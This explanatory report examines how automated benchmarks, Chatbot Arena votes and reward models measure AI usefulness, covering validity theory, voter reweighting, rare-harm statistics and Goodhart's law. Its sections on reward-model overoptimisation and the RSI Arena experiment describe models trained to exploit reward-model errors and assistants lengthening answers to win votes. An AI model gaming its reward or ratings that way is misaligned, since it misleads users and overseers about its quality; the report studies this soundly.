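# How well automated benchmarks and crowd feedback measure the way AI systems serve their users

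## What benchmarks and crowd ratings measure

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. People use chatbots for help with school essays, computer code and health worries. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

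Developers, buyers and governments want to know how well AI systems serve their users and how safe the systems are. They mostly rely on automated benchmarks and crowd feedback. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that a program applies. Crowd feedback consists of judgments of AI answers by many people who stand in for end users, either volunteers who vote on a website or members of a paid panel. End users come to an AI system for their own purposes, not to test it.

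Benchmarks and crowd ratings can both give a wrong picture of an AI system, as shown by what each one records when somebody asks a chatbot for help.

### One question about a fever

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot late in the evening whether their two-year-old, who has had a fever since morning and won't eat, needs to see a doctor that night. The chatbot replies with four paragraphs. The parent reads them and decides whether to go, and over the next day or two the child gets better or worse.

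A multiple-choice medical benchmark would not contain this exchange. MedQA, a widely used one, consists of questions from licensing exams for doctors, so its closest equivalent would be an exam question about a feverish child. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023), which draws on the 12,723 English questions in MedQA, reproduces one about an unconscious 18-year-old who smells of alcohol. The question gives his blood test results and medical history, then asks which of four chemical reactions his liver cells now favour. The benchmark records whether the model picks the right option. As *AgentClinic* (2024) points out, the model gets all the context along with the question, including history, demographic details and symptoms. A parent's message leaves most of that out, and a good reply might have to start by asking for it.

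An automated judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, can work with something closer to the real conversation. A test designer gives it the parent's message, the chatbot's reply and a list of things a good reply should contain, such as a question about how much the child is drinking. The judge then grades the text, but the grade doesn't measure whether a tired parent would understand the reply unless the designer included that on the list.

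On a voting website, a volunteer might type the same sentence out of curiosity, or because their own child was ill last month. Two unnamed models reply side by side, the volunteer clicks on the better reply, and the site records a preference for that model over the other. A paid rater might make the same comparison under instructions, or might score a single reply, say four out of five for helpfulness. That score depends on what the rater takes a four to mean and on whether they can tell sound medical advice from advice that merely reads well.

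Only the thumbs-up button under the reply involves the actual parent. If the parent presses it, they probably do so that evening, while the child still has a fever. They may press it out of relief, agreement or politeness, and the company can't tell which.

None of these records show what happened to the child. To find out, someone would have to contact the family or link the conversation to a clinic's files. To judge the chatbot's effect, they would also have to estimate what the parent would have done without it.

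### How a benchmark is built and scored

Test designers begin by deciding what they want to measure. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, asks testers to define this "measurement construct" precisely and in advance. A test could measure skill at answering medical exam questions, for example, or usefulness to worried parents, which is much harder to define. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures, and external validity to the degree that its results hold for other people, tasks and settings.

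The designers then collect questions and settle on a correct answer for each. A program sends the questions to the model and compares its replies with the answer key. The score is usually the share of correct answers, so a model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right scores 90%.

A model's benchmark score can also depend on how its answers are marked and how the options are ordered. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. In early trials, the grading program failed models that had picked the right option but written it in an unexpected format. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the instructions called for a short answer. The researchers therefore wrote a more forgiving grader, which accepts the letter, the text of the option or both, ignores capitals and punctuation, and tries to allow for negation. The order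 of the options also affected scores. On one small benchmark, the best and worst runs of the model Grok 4 differed by 11 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the options between runs, and by 2 points when they kept the order fixed.

A program can't grade free-text answers by checking a letter, as it can with multiple-choice questions. Researchers used to pay people to grade them, which was expensive, or had a program count the words a reply shared with a reference answer, which tends to fail when the reply uses a synonym or an abbreviation. Warner and colleagues instead used models as judges, with two different models for almost every benchmark of this kind to avoid the biases of a single judge. These tests still count as automated benchmarks because no person grades the individual answers.

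A percentage also means little apart from the test that produced it. The models in *Medmarks* averaged 78% on MedQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions. Neither figure is the probability that a model will give a user good advice about a fever. Warner and colleagues warn that benchmark performance "is not equivalent to clinical competence".

### How votes become a ranking

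A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers or models is better, sometimes with ties allowed. The best-known collection comes from Chatbot Arena, or Arena, a free public website that began collecting votes in April 2023. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site works. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the first model, voting for the second, calling it a tie, or marking both answers as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

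Arena's designers asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is difficult to hold so many strangers to one grading standard. Later data support that choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and the same rise appeared among individual voters followed over time. People had become harder to please, but across the unchanged pairs in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

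To get from votes to a ranking, Arena gives each model a Bradley-Terry rating. This is a strength score fitted so that the gap between two models predicts how often voters prefer one to the other. If RA and RB are the ratings of models A and B, then:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((RB - RA)/400))

If model A has a rating of 1,300 and model B has 1,200, RB - RA is -100, and dividing by 400 gives -0.25. Ten to the power of -0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so voters should prefer A about 64% of the time. The figure is 50% for equal ratings and 76% for a lead of 200 points.

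A lead that looks large on a leaderboard can reflect a modest difference in how often voters prefer one model to another. Arena once found what it called a significant difference between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, rated 1,201 and 1,152. By the rating formula, voters would choose the higher-rated version 57% of the time.

The number 400 comes from chess. According to a course text from the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation had already decided that 200 points should separate one class of player from the next, and Arpad Elo built his rating formula around that gap. Arena multiplies its fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step it describes as purely cosmetic. Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula, so the added 1,000 cancels out and a rating of 1,300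 has no meaning by itself.

A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Because every model is on the same scale, the ratings also predict results between models that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A should beat C 76% of the time. Arena originally used Elo's own method, which adjusts a rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. It switched because most models, unlike chess players, do not change from one game to the next, and because it had the whole history of votes. Chiang and colleagues also calculate a margin of error for each rating, and they rank one model above another only when the two ranges do not overlap.

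These comparisons measure only relative preference. Model A could win 64% of comparisons with model B because its answers were usually slightly better, because they were far better, or because both models gave poor advice about fevers and A phrased it more warmly.

### The people behind the ratings

Reports on AI often say that "users" preferred some model. The word can refer to at least five groups of people.

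Volunteer voters come to a site like Arena because it interests them or offers free access to many models. Nobody selects them, they choose their own prompts, and they know they are comparing models.

Paid panel members follow instructions, and researchers can recruit them by age or background. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through the research recruitment company Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant picked a subject and talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or declared a tie on five criteria: task performance, style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and overall quality. A language model screened messages for low effort, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings.

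Expert testers are fewer than crowd raters, and they look for particular faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes staff who spend a good deal of time with each new model before release, doing what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Their judgments are hard to quantify.

People who press a feedback button are end users with real requests, but they are self-selected, and those with strong reactions are presumably more likely to press it. OpenAI also looks at these clicks in A/B tests, where it gives a new version of a model to a small number of users and compares the results with those of the existing version. It does not report what share of people use the button.

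Users also include everyone who reads an answer, acts on it and leaves without rating it. OpenAI alone has about 50,000 weekly users for every member of Petrova and colleagues' panel. A well-chosen sample of a few thousand people can describe a whole country, so a panel can be small and still be useful. But the people who judge a system may not resemble the people who use it, or bring the same kinds of requests to it.

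### Why evaluators use them anyway

Benchmarks and crowd ratings are cheap and fast, and they put many models through the same procedure. Chiang and colleagues, who built Arena partly out of dissatisfaction with fixed tests, still call such tests "inexpensive and reproducible". Warner and colleagues published their code, so other teams can run the same questions on new models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that benchmarks cannot meet every aim of evaluation, but recommends them for organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

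Scoring against an answer key also catches errors that human judges may miss, such as a confident wrong answer about a fever that a volunteer may well prefer. Votes can be used to judge responses to requests that have no single right answer, such as a letter of condolence. Because visitors to Arena write their own prompts, developers also have less chance of training a model on the test questions beforehand.

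Following families for weeks after they consult a chatbot would require recruitment, consent and a comparison group. Speed matters because the chatbot might have changed by the end of such a study. OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it within a year.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends automated tests, but warns that automating the grading can push testers towards qualities that are easy to score automatically and away from the quality they care about. In its guide, the network tells testers to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and to use the tests to complement other methods.

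### Ratings as training material

Developers also use human judgments of AI answers to train the models. According to OpenAI, its engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the engineers adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal taken directly from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

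People cannot rate every response a model writes during training, so developers often build a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Reward models frequently use the same Bradley-Terry model that ranks chatbots, but with less data on each item compared. Arena voters compare the same two models repeatedly, whereas in reward modelling, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, each answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once. The date of a judgment can also matter. Chen and colleagues found that an answer acceptable to voters in 2023 was less likely to satisfy them in 2024.

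Benchmarks can serve as training material in the same way. Eight of the datasets in *Medmarks*, including MedQA, have separate training questions. Warner and colleagues used three of these datasets to train a small model, with the benchmark's scoring rule as the reward.

Crowd ratings are therefore not an independent measure of a system trained on similar ratings. If raters tend to favour a reassuring reply about a fever over a correct one, training on their choices will make reassuring replies more common, and the new model will score higher on a leaderboard that collects the same kind of choice.

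## The theory of why scores and users' experience can differ

A higher leaderboard score may or may not mean that users are better off. To work out when it does, an evaluator needs exact definitions of the score and of the benefit to users.

A chatbot's benefit over a month is the average effect of its conversations on its end users. The effect of each conversation is how much better or worse off it leaves the user than if they had done without the chatbot, for instance by phoning a nurse. This average covers the system's own users, the tasks they bring and the conversations they actually have. A test score is also an average, but it covers test items or raters' judgments, and it includes only what the scoring rule counts.

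A model's score and its benefit to users must be on the same scale before we can subtract one from the other. Suppose the score is the percentage of test items that the model handles well, and the benefit is the percentage of conversations that leave the user better off.

### Four differences between a test and real use

A test can differ from real use in its tasks, its users, its form of interaction and its measure of success. In the case of the feverish child, the test uses an exam question instead of the parent's own, a researcher or volunteer instead of the parent, and one complete message instead of a conversation. It measures success by correct options or votes instead of the child's health.

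To find out how much each difference matters, an evaluator could start with the test and replace one element at a time with the real thing. Each replacement changes the result by some amount. After the fourth, nothing of the test remains, so the changes add up to the whole gap:

benefit - score = change from tasks + change from people + change from interaction + change from yardstick

The total is the same whatever the order of the replacements, but the size of each part is not. These invented success rates for a medical chatbot vary only the tasks and the interaction:

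| | Exam cases | Parents' own cases |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher enters the full case | 90% | 80% |
| Parent describes the case | 85% | 50% |

The score falls by 40 points from the top left to the bottom right. If the evaluator changes the tasks first, they account for 10 points of the drop and the interaction for 30. If the evaluator changes the interaction first, it accounts for only 5 points and the tasks for 35. Each change lowers the score more when the other has already been made, because a parent can copy out a written exam case but has to decide what to mention about a sick child.

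*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) uses a similar sum, with one term for each assumption that connects a medical benchmark to its use in practice. The terms depend on the order of the assumptions, so the paper offers the sum only as a rough guide to which assumptions to test first. An assumption that accounts for a large loss in several orders is a good candidate.

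### Construct and external validity

Psychologists faced these problems decades ago when testing people. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out several ways to defend a test. An employer who asks job applicants to manipulate blocks uses the scores only to predict how well they will work, and can check the test by comparing scores with later performance. A spelling test needs a different defence, which is that its words are a fair sample of the words people should be able to spell.

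Neither defence is enough for a quality such as anxiety, which has no agreed outside measure. Cronbach and Meehl argued that the validity of such tests, called construct validity, has to rest on many pieces of evidence. They imagined a test on which students with higher scores have sweatier palms after hearing that they failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If high scorers also strike their friends as tense, and the scores are unrelated to career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

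"Helpfulness to users" is one such quality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes the construct validity of AI benchmarks from their reliability. Removing leaked questions and incorrect labels makes a benchmark more reliable, but the benchmark may still measure the wrong thing.

Cronbach and Meehl also gave a reason not to side automatically with human judgment. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then turned out to be more consistent than touch, and people now trust the reading when the two differ. A benchmark whose results differ from voters' preferences could likewise be the better measure, though its designers would need other evidence to show that.

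The concept of external validity comes from research on experiments. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, which built on an earlier paper by Campbell, Campbell and Stanley (1963) asked to what "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" a result can be generalised. For a chatbot test, these include other users, ways of using the system, versions of it and measures of success. Campbell and Stanley thought the question could never be answered completely. They also warned that features that increase an experiment's internal validity can reduce its external validity. Benchmarks have this problem because identical prompts make the comparison between models fair but make the test less like ordinary use.

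Evidence for each step of an inference from test scores to real use may not support the whole inference. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from legal work. One study might test a model on legal questions that come with all the relevant text, while another might examine memos written by a search-equipped tool and checked by lawyers. Both studies could be sound without the first supporting the second, because they concern different systems and tasks. Adding more questions of the first kind wouldn't help much, because high scores would be equally consistent with good legal reasoning and with recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources.

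Reynolds also cites legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

### How the wrong mix of voters reverses a ranking

A difference in people alone can put the wrong model first. Suppose visitors to a voting website compare models A and B. Among technical people, such as programmers, A wins 60% of comparisons. Among everyone else it wins 40%. If 80% of the voters are technical, A's share of the votes is:

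0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 42 points. But if only 30% of the people who use these models are technical, A's share among users would be:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

Users therefore prefer B by about 28 points. The site names the wrong winner even though no voter cheated and it counted the votes correctly. Collecting more votes from the same crowd would make this wrong result look more certain, because the margin of error with 10,000 votes is only about one percentage point.

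Post-stratification corrects this error by reweighting the votes. As *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) explains, each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Technical voters get a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the others get 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Out of 1,000 votes, A wins 480 of the 800 from technical people and 80 of the 200 from others. The weighted total is 480 × 0.375 + 80 × 3.5 = 460, or the correct 46%. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because the 200 votes from non-technical people now carry 70% of the weight. The whole set is about as informative as 400 votes from a random sample of users.

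Weighting votes works only if the site has recorded who is technical and has some voters from every group, since an empty group can't be weighted. The recorded trait must also be relevant to how people vote. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias. Weighting doesn't correct for differences within a group. A retired teacher who seeks out a website for comparing chatbots, for example, may judge answers differently from other retired teachers.

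Researchers also have to choose which population their results should represent. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of 1,999 users, argues for weighting to AI users rather than all adults, because AI use rises with education and falls with age. Petrova and colleagues weighted their panel's votes to census figures, so their ranking is closer to what the adult public would prefer than to what current users prefer. Either population could be the right target, depending on whether the evaluator cares about current users or everyone who might become one.

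Even perfectly weighted votes still come from conversations on a voting site, with prompts that voters chose, and still record which answer people liked.

Evaluators can reweight tasks by the same logic. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark score as an average over a particular mix of easy and hard questions. If one model is better on easy questions and another on hard ones, the mix determines which scores higher. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) shows how to adjust scores to the mix of requests a system receives in use. The adjustment assumes the model does as well on each type of request in use as in the test. That is doubtful for the fever question, which changes a good deal when a parent asks it, even if both versions fall under "children's health".

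### Harms that are too rare for a test to catch

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a developer tests it on 500. Each conversation has a 0.999 chance of being safe, so the chance that all 500 are safe and the developer sees no problem is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

A clean test, one that finds no cases of harm, puts only an upper limit on the rate of harm. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n conversations is (1 - p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the usual 95% limit. After 500 clean conversations, the rate could be as high as 0.6%, six times the true rate in this example. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean conversations, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Very low rates matter for a system as widely used as ChatGPT. If each of its 1.2 billion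 weekly users had one conversation a week, a harm that occurred once in a million conversations would occur about 1,200 times a week.

Comparing two versions is even harder. A developer who wants an 80% chance of noticing that an update has doubled the rate of harm, from 1 to 2 in 1,000, needs roughly 23,500 conversations with each version. The change is hard to see in an average score, because the extra harm lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

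Testers are more likely to find dangerous advice if they test the kinds of conversation where they expect it. Suppose it occurs only in conversations about medicines for children, which make up 2% of the total, and that 5% of those conversations contain it. Testers who ran 500 such conversations would find about 25 cases. To calculate the rate across all conversations, the developer would also need the 2% figure, which comes from records of use. Targeted tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

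### Goodhart's law

The gap between score and benefit can grow once developers use the score to choose or train their systems. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody relies on them "for control purposes". Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

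*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a measure can diverge from the goal it stands for when people optimize for it. The simplest, called regressional, can arise just from picking the highest scorer. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The versions differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds random error with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner will score 5.3 points above the mean, but its quality will be only 2.6 points above it, and the rest of its lead is luck. The developer still ends up with a better model than average, but the published score exaggerates how much better. This can happen when companies test many variants privately on a leaderboard and release only the best result.

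Extremal failures occur when a relationship holds in the ordinary range but not outside it. Among answers of 50 to 300 words, voters may be right that longer ones tend to be more useful. A model heavily trained on their votes might write a 2,000-word answer that a worried parent wouldn't finish.

In causal failures, somebody changes the score without changing the quality it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' grades. Training a model on the test questions has much the same effect, whether the developer does it on purpose or collects the questions by accident with other web text. Adversarial failures involve another party with its own aims. If hospitals bought chatbots by their MedQA scores, sellers would have a reason to work on MedQA and neglect everything else.

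Checking a score before adopting it therefore offers limited protection. A designer might correctly find that a benchmark closely tracks usefulness among existing models, but those models were built before anyone trained for that benchmark, and the relationship may not hold once developers do.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. The researchers used one large reward model in place of human raters, so they could compare its "true" ratings with a smaller model's predictions of them. As they optimised a chatbot against the predictions, the true rating rose and then fell.

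How soon this happens depends on how many human comparisons went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that a given number can support:

largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far training has moved the model's choice of answers from where it started, and σ measures how much the answers vary in quality. More training can help while K is smaller than log(pM). Beyond that point, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and the developer risks training the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Extra data raises the limit on the gain slowly. Ignoring p, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the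 limit by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts from Arena, again using a large model instead of human raters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They defined the raters' preferences as the goal, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people like and what benefits them. Collecting more comparisons would not reduce that difference.

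Majka and El-Mhamdi show that whether optimising for a score harms quality depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. In the case they call benign, quality and error both follow bell curves, and quality varies more. Selecting for ever higher scores then keeps raising quality, even though the score becomes a less reliable guide to which of the top scorers is best. But if huge errors are much more common than huge differences in quality, an extreme score almost always reflects an extreme error. In their example, where large errors go together with low quality, quality falls towards its minimum as the score rises. They call for studies of which kind of error is common in practice.

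### When a flawed score still ranks systems correctly

An evaluator who only needs to choose between two systems can make do with a less accurate score. If each system's gap is its benefit minus its score, then:

benefit of A - benefit of B = (score of A - score of B) + (gap of A - gap of B)

Suppose system A scores 85% on a benchmark and system B scores 80%. If both drop 40 points in real use, A is still ahead, 45% to 40%. If A drops 47 points and B drops 40, B is ahead, 40% to 38%. The benchmark ranking is wrong only when A's extra drop is larger than its lead, so large leads are more reliable than small ones.

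Some rankings also stay the same whatever the mix of people or tasks. In the earlier example, voters put the wrong model first because technical people and others disagreed about which was better. If A had won in both groups, no reweighting could have reversed the result. Similarly, a model that does better at every level of difficulty stays ahead whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. These rankings can still be wrong if they are based on the wrong measure.

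The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks mainly as a way to rank models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he points to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. Models' accuracy changed from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, but their ranking largely stayed the same. The ranking held even on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible.

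Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to language models. A weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because its training text included more material similar to the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Popular language benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to the comparison can change how the strongest models rank.

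*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary benchmark scores reproduce a ranking by preference. The researchers used results from more than 4,000 models on five benchmarks, and simulated preferences for helpful or honest answers with reward models. Among the largest models, the ordinary scores put pairs in the preferred order between 48% and 57% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Weighting each question by how well it predicted the preferences among smaller models raised this to between 62% and 78%. The questions evidently held useful information that the plain average obscured, at least about reward models' preferences, which may differ from people's. Learning the weights required about 1,000 models whose place in the preference ranking was already known.

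## Comparisons of benchmark scores with what users do and prefer

Chatbot companies keep records of what people ask for, so researchers can compare those requests with the questions in benchmarks. Researchers can also have people rate the models that a benchmark has scored, and see whether the ratings and the scores rank the models in the same order.

### What people ask chatbots for

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them.

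By June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. Practical guidance means advice fitted to the person asking, such as a workout plan or help with schoolwork. It made up about 29% of use, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, while information and writing made up 24% each. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users gave ChatGPT a text to edit, translate or criticise. About 10% of messages asked for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2% were about computer programming.

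The parent's question about a fever would probably count as practical guidance. It would also be among the 49% of messages in which people want information or advice to help them decide something. In another 40%, people want a finished product such as an email, and in the remaining 11% they express views or feelings without asking for anything.

These shares describe adults who log in to ChatGPT's consumer plans. Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, deleted conversations and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Requests to other chatbots differ, and the study cites an analysis of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. The mix also changes quickly. United Nations University reports that information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use while writing fell from 36%, so a benchmark that matched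 the earlier mix would soon have been out of date. OpenAI has since published usage data up to the third quarter of 2026, including which topics are more common in different groups, and test designers could use this data to keep benchmarks current.

### What benchmarks contain

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers.

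Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks tested complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer someone's request. About 41% included tasks their designers had made up, such as fictional conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believed. About 37% included exam-style questions or similar stand-ins for real tasks.

The scoring rules also limit what these benchmarks can cover. About 81% scored at least part of the answers by exact match with a key, and 13% used human ratings. Exact matching works for a chemistry question but not for editing an email, which can be done well in many ways. The benchmarks' subject matter is closer to actual use than one might expect. Code generation was the topic of 5.7% of them, which is close to programming's share of ChatGPT messages.

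Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". To make a test represent a wider set of tasks, designers can define the whole set and draw questions from it at random. Only 17% of the papers did this for any of their questions, while 12% took all their questions from whatever dataset was easy to get and 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of using convenient datasets with AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its setters choose numbers that people can work with by hand, so a good AIME score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

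About half of the papers (53%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models, so readers of the other papers can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance.

The review covers academic papers up to 2024, leaves out developers' private tests, and gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the shortage of real tasks is too large for coding errors to explain.

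### Benchmarks and votes on ten models

A benchmark made of artificial tasks could still rank models in the order people prefer. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark scores with people's preferences in an experiment on whether AI agents can train other models. Ten agents, each running on a different leading model, had six days to turn the same raw language model into an assistant. The researchers scored the assistants on 20 benchmarks and for four days ran a voting site modelled on Arena.

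They measured each assistant's progress from the raw model, at 0%, towards the finished version by the chip company NVIDIA, at 100%. An assistant's overall benchmark result is its median progress on 12 benchmarks. To compare this with the votes, the researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. For ten models without ties, the formula is:

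rank correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank)/990

The vote ranking below allows for visitors' liking for long and heavily formatted answers:

| Agent that trained the assistant | Rank by votes | Rank by benchmarks | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 9 |
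| Kimi K3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Step 5 Preview | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 46, which gives a correlation of 0.72. Without the allowance for style, it is 0.73.

Correlations for single benchmarks ranged much more widely. WildBench, in which an automated judge rates chat answers, had a correlation of 0.95 with the votes. Four swaps of neighbouring models would turn its ranking into the voters' ranking. Arena-Hard, which also uses an automated judge and takes its questions from Arena, had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.10 for the 2026 AIME and -0.30 for HMMT, both mathematics competitions.

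The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth of ten in the votes. Muse Spark 1.3 had trained it on long chains of reasoning, which helped with competition problems. But in 8.6% of its answers to visitors, the reasoning used up the length limit and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

Some of the agreement between benchmark scores and votes has little to do with the skill a benchmark is supposed to measure. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. GPQA's scoring program looks for a closing line that states the chosen option. Step 5 Preview's assistant left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. Visitors also ranked this assistant near the bottom, so its formatting mistakes raised the correlation.

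### Who voted, and what ten models can show

The voters were visitors to the site, some at COLM, a research conference on language modelling, and others online. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had time to read both answers. The ratings use 795 of these, because the researchers excluded comparisons in which the models could search the web. Visitors' questions also differed from ordinary use. Mathematics made up 12% of them and writing 7%, compared with about a quarter of ChatGPT use for writing.

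With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The overall correlation of 0.73 does, but by a standard approximation the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.94. With 20 benchmarks, we would also expect about one to exceed 0.65 by chance, though chance is unlikely to produce a correlation as high as WildBench's. All ten assistants were built from the same raw model, so the results may not apply to commercial chatbots that differ in size and design.

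An assistant's median answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with its unadjusted rating, so length would have predicted the vote ranking slightly better than 12 capability tests did. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Automated judges also tend to favour long answers, which may explain part of WildBench's close match with the votes.

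In a second stage, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days of training. In a new round of voting, the correlation between benchmarks and votes, after adjusting for style, fell from 0.72 to 0.30. With so few models, chance could explain a fall of that size. The gains on the two measures were also unrelated (correlation -0.19). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's assistant, whose median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words), gained 172 rating points on NVIDIA's version but only 4 points of benchmark progress. Longer answers don't explain all the rating gains, since Step 5 Preview's assistant gained 98 rating points with answers about as long as before.

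### Ten-minute conversations with voice assistants

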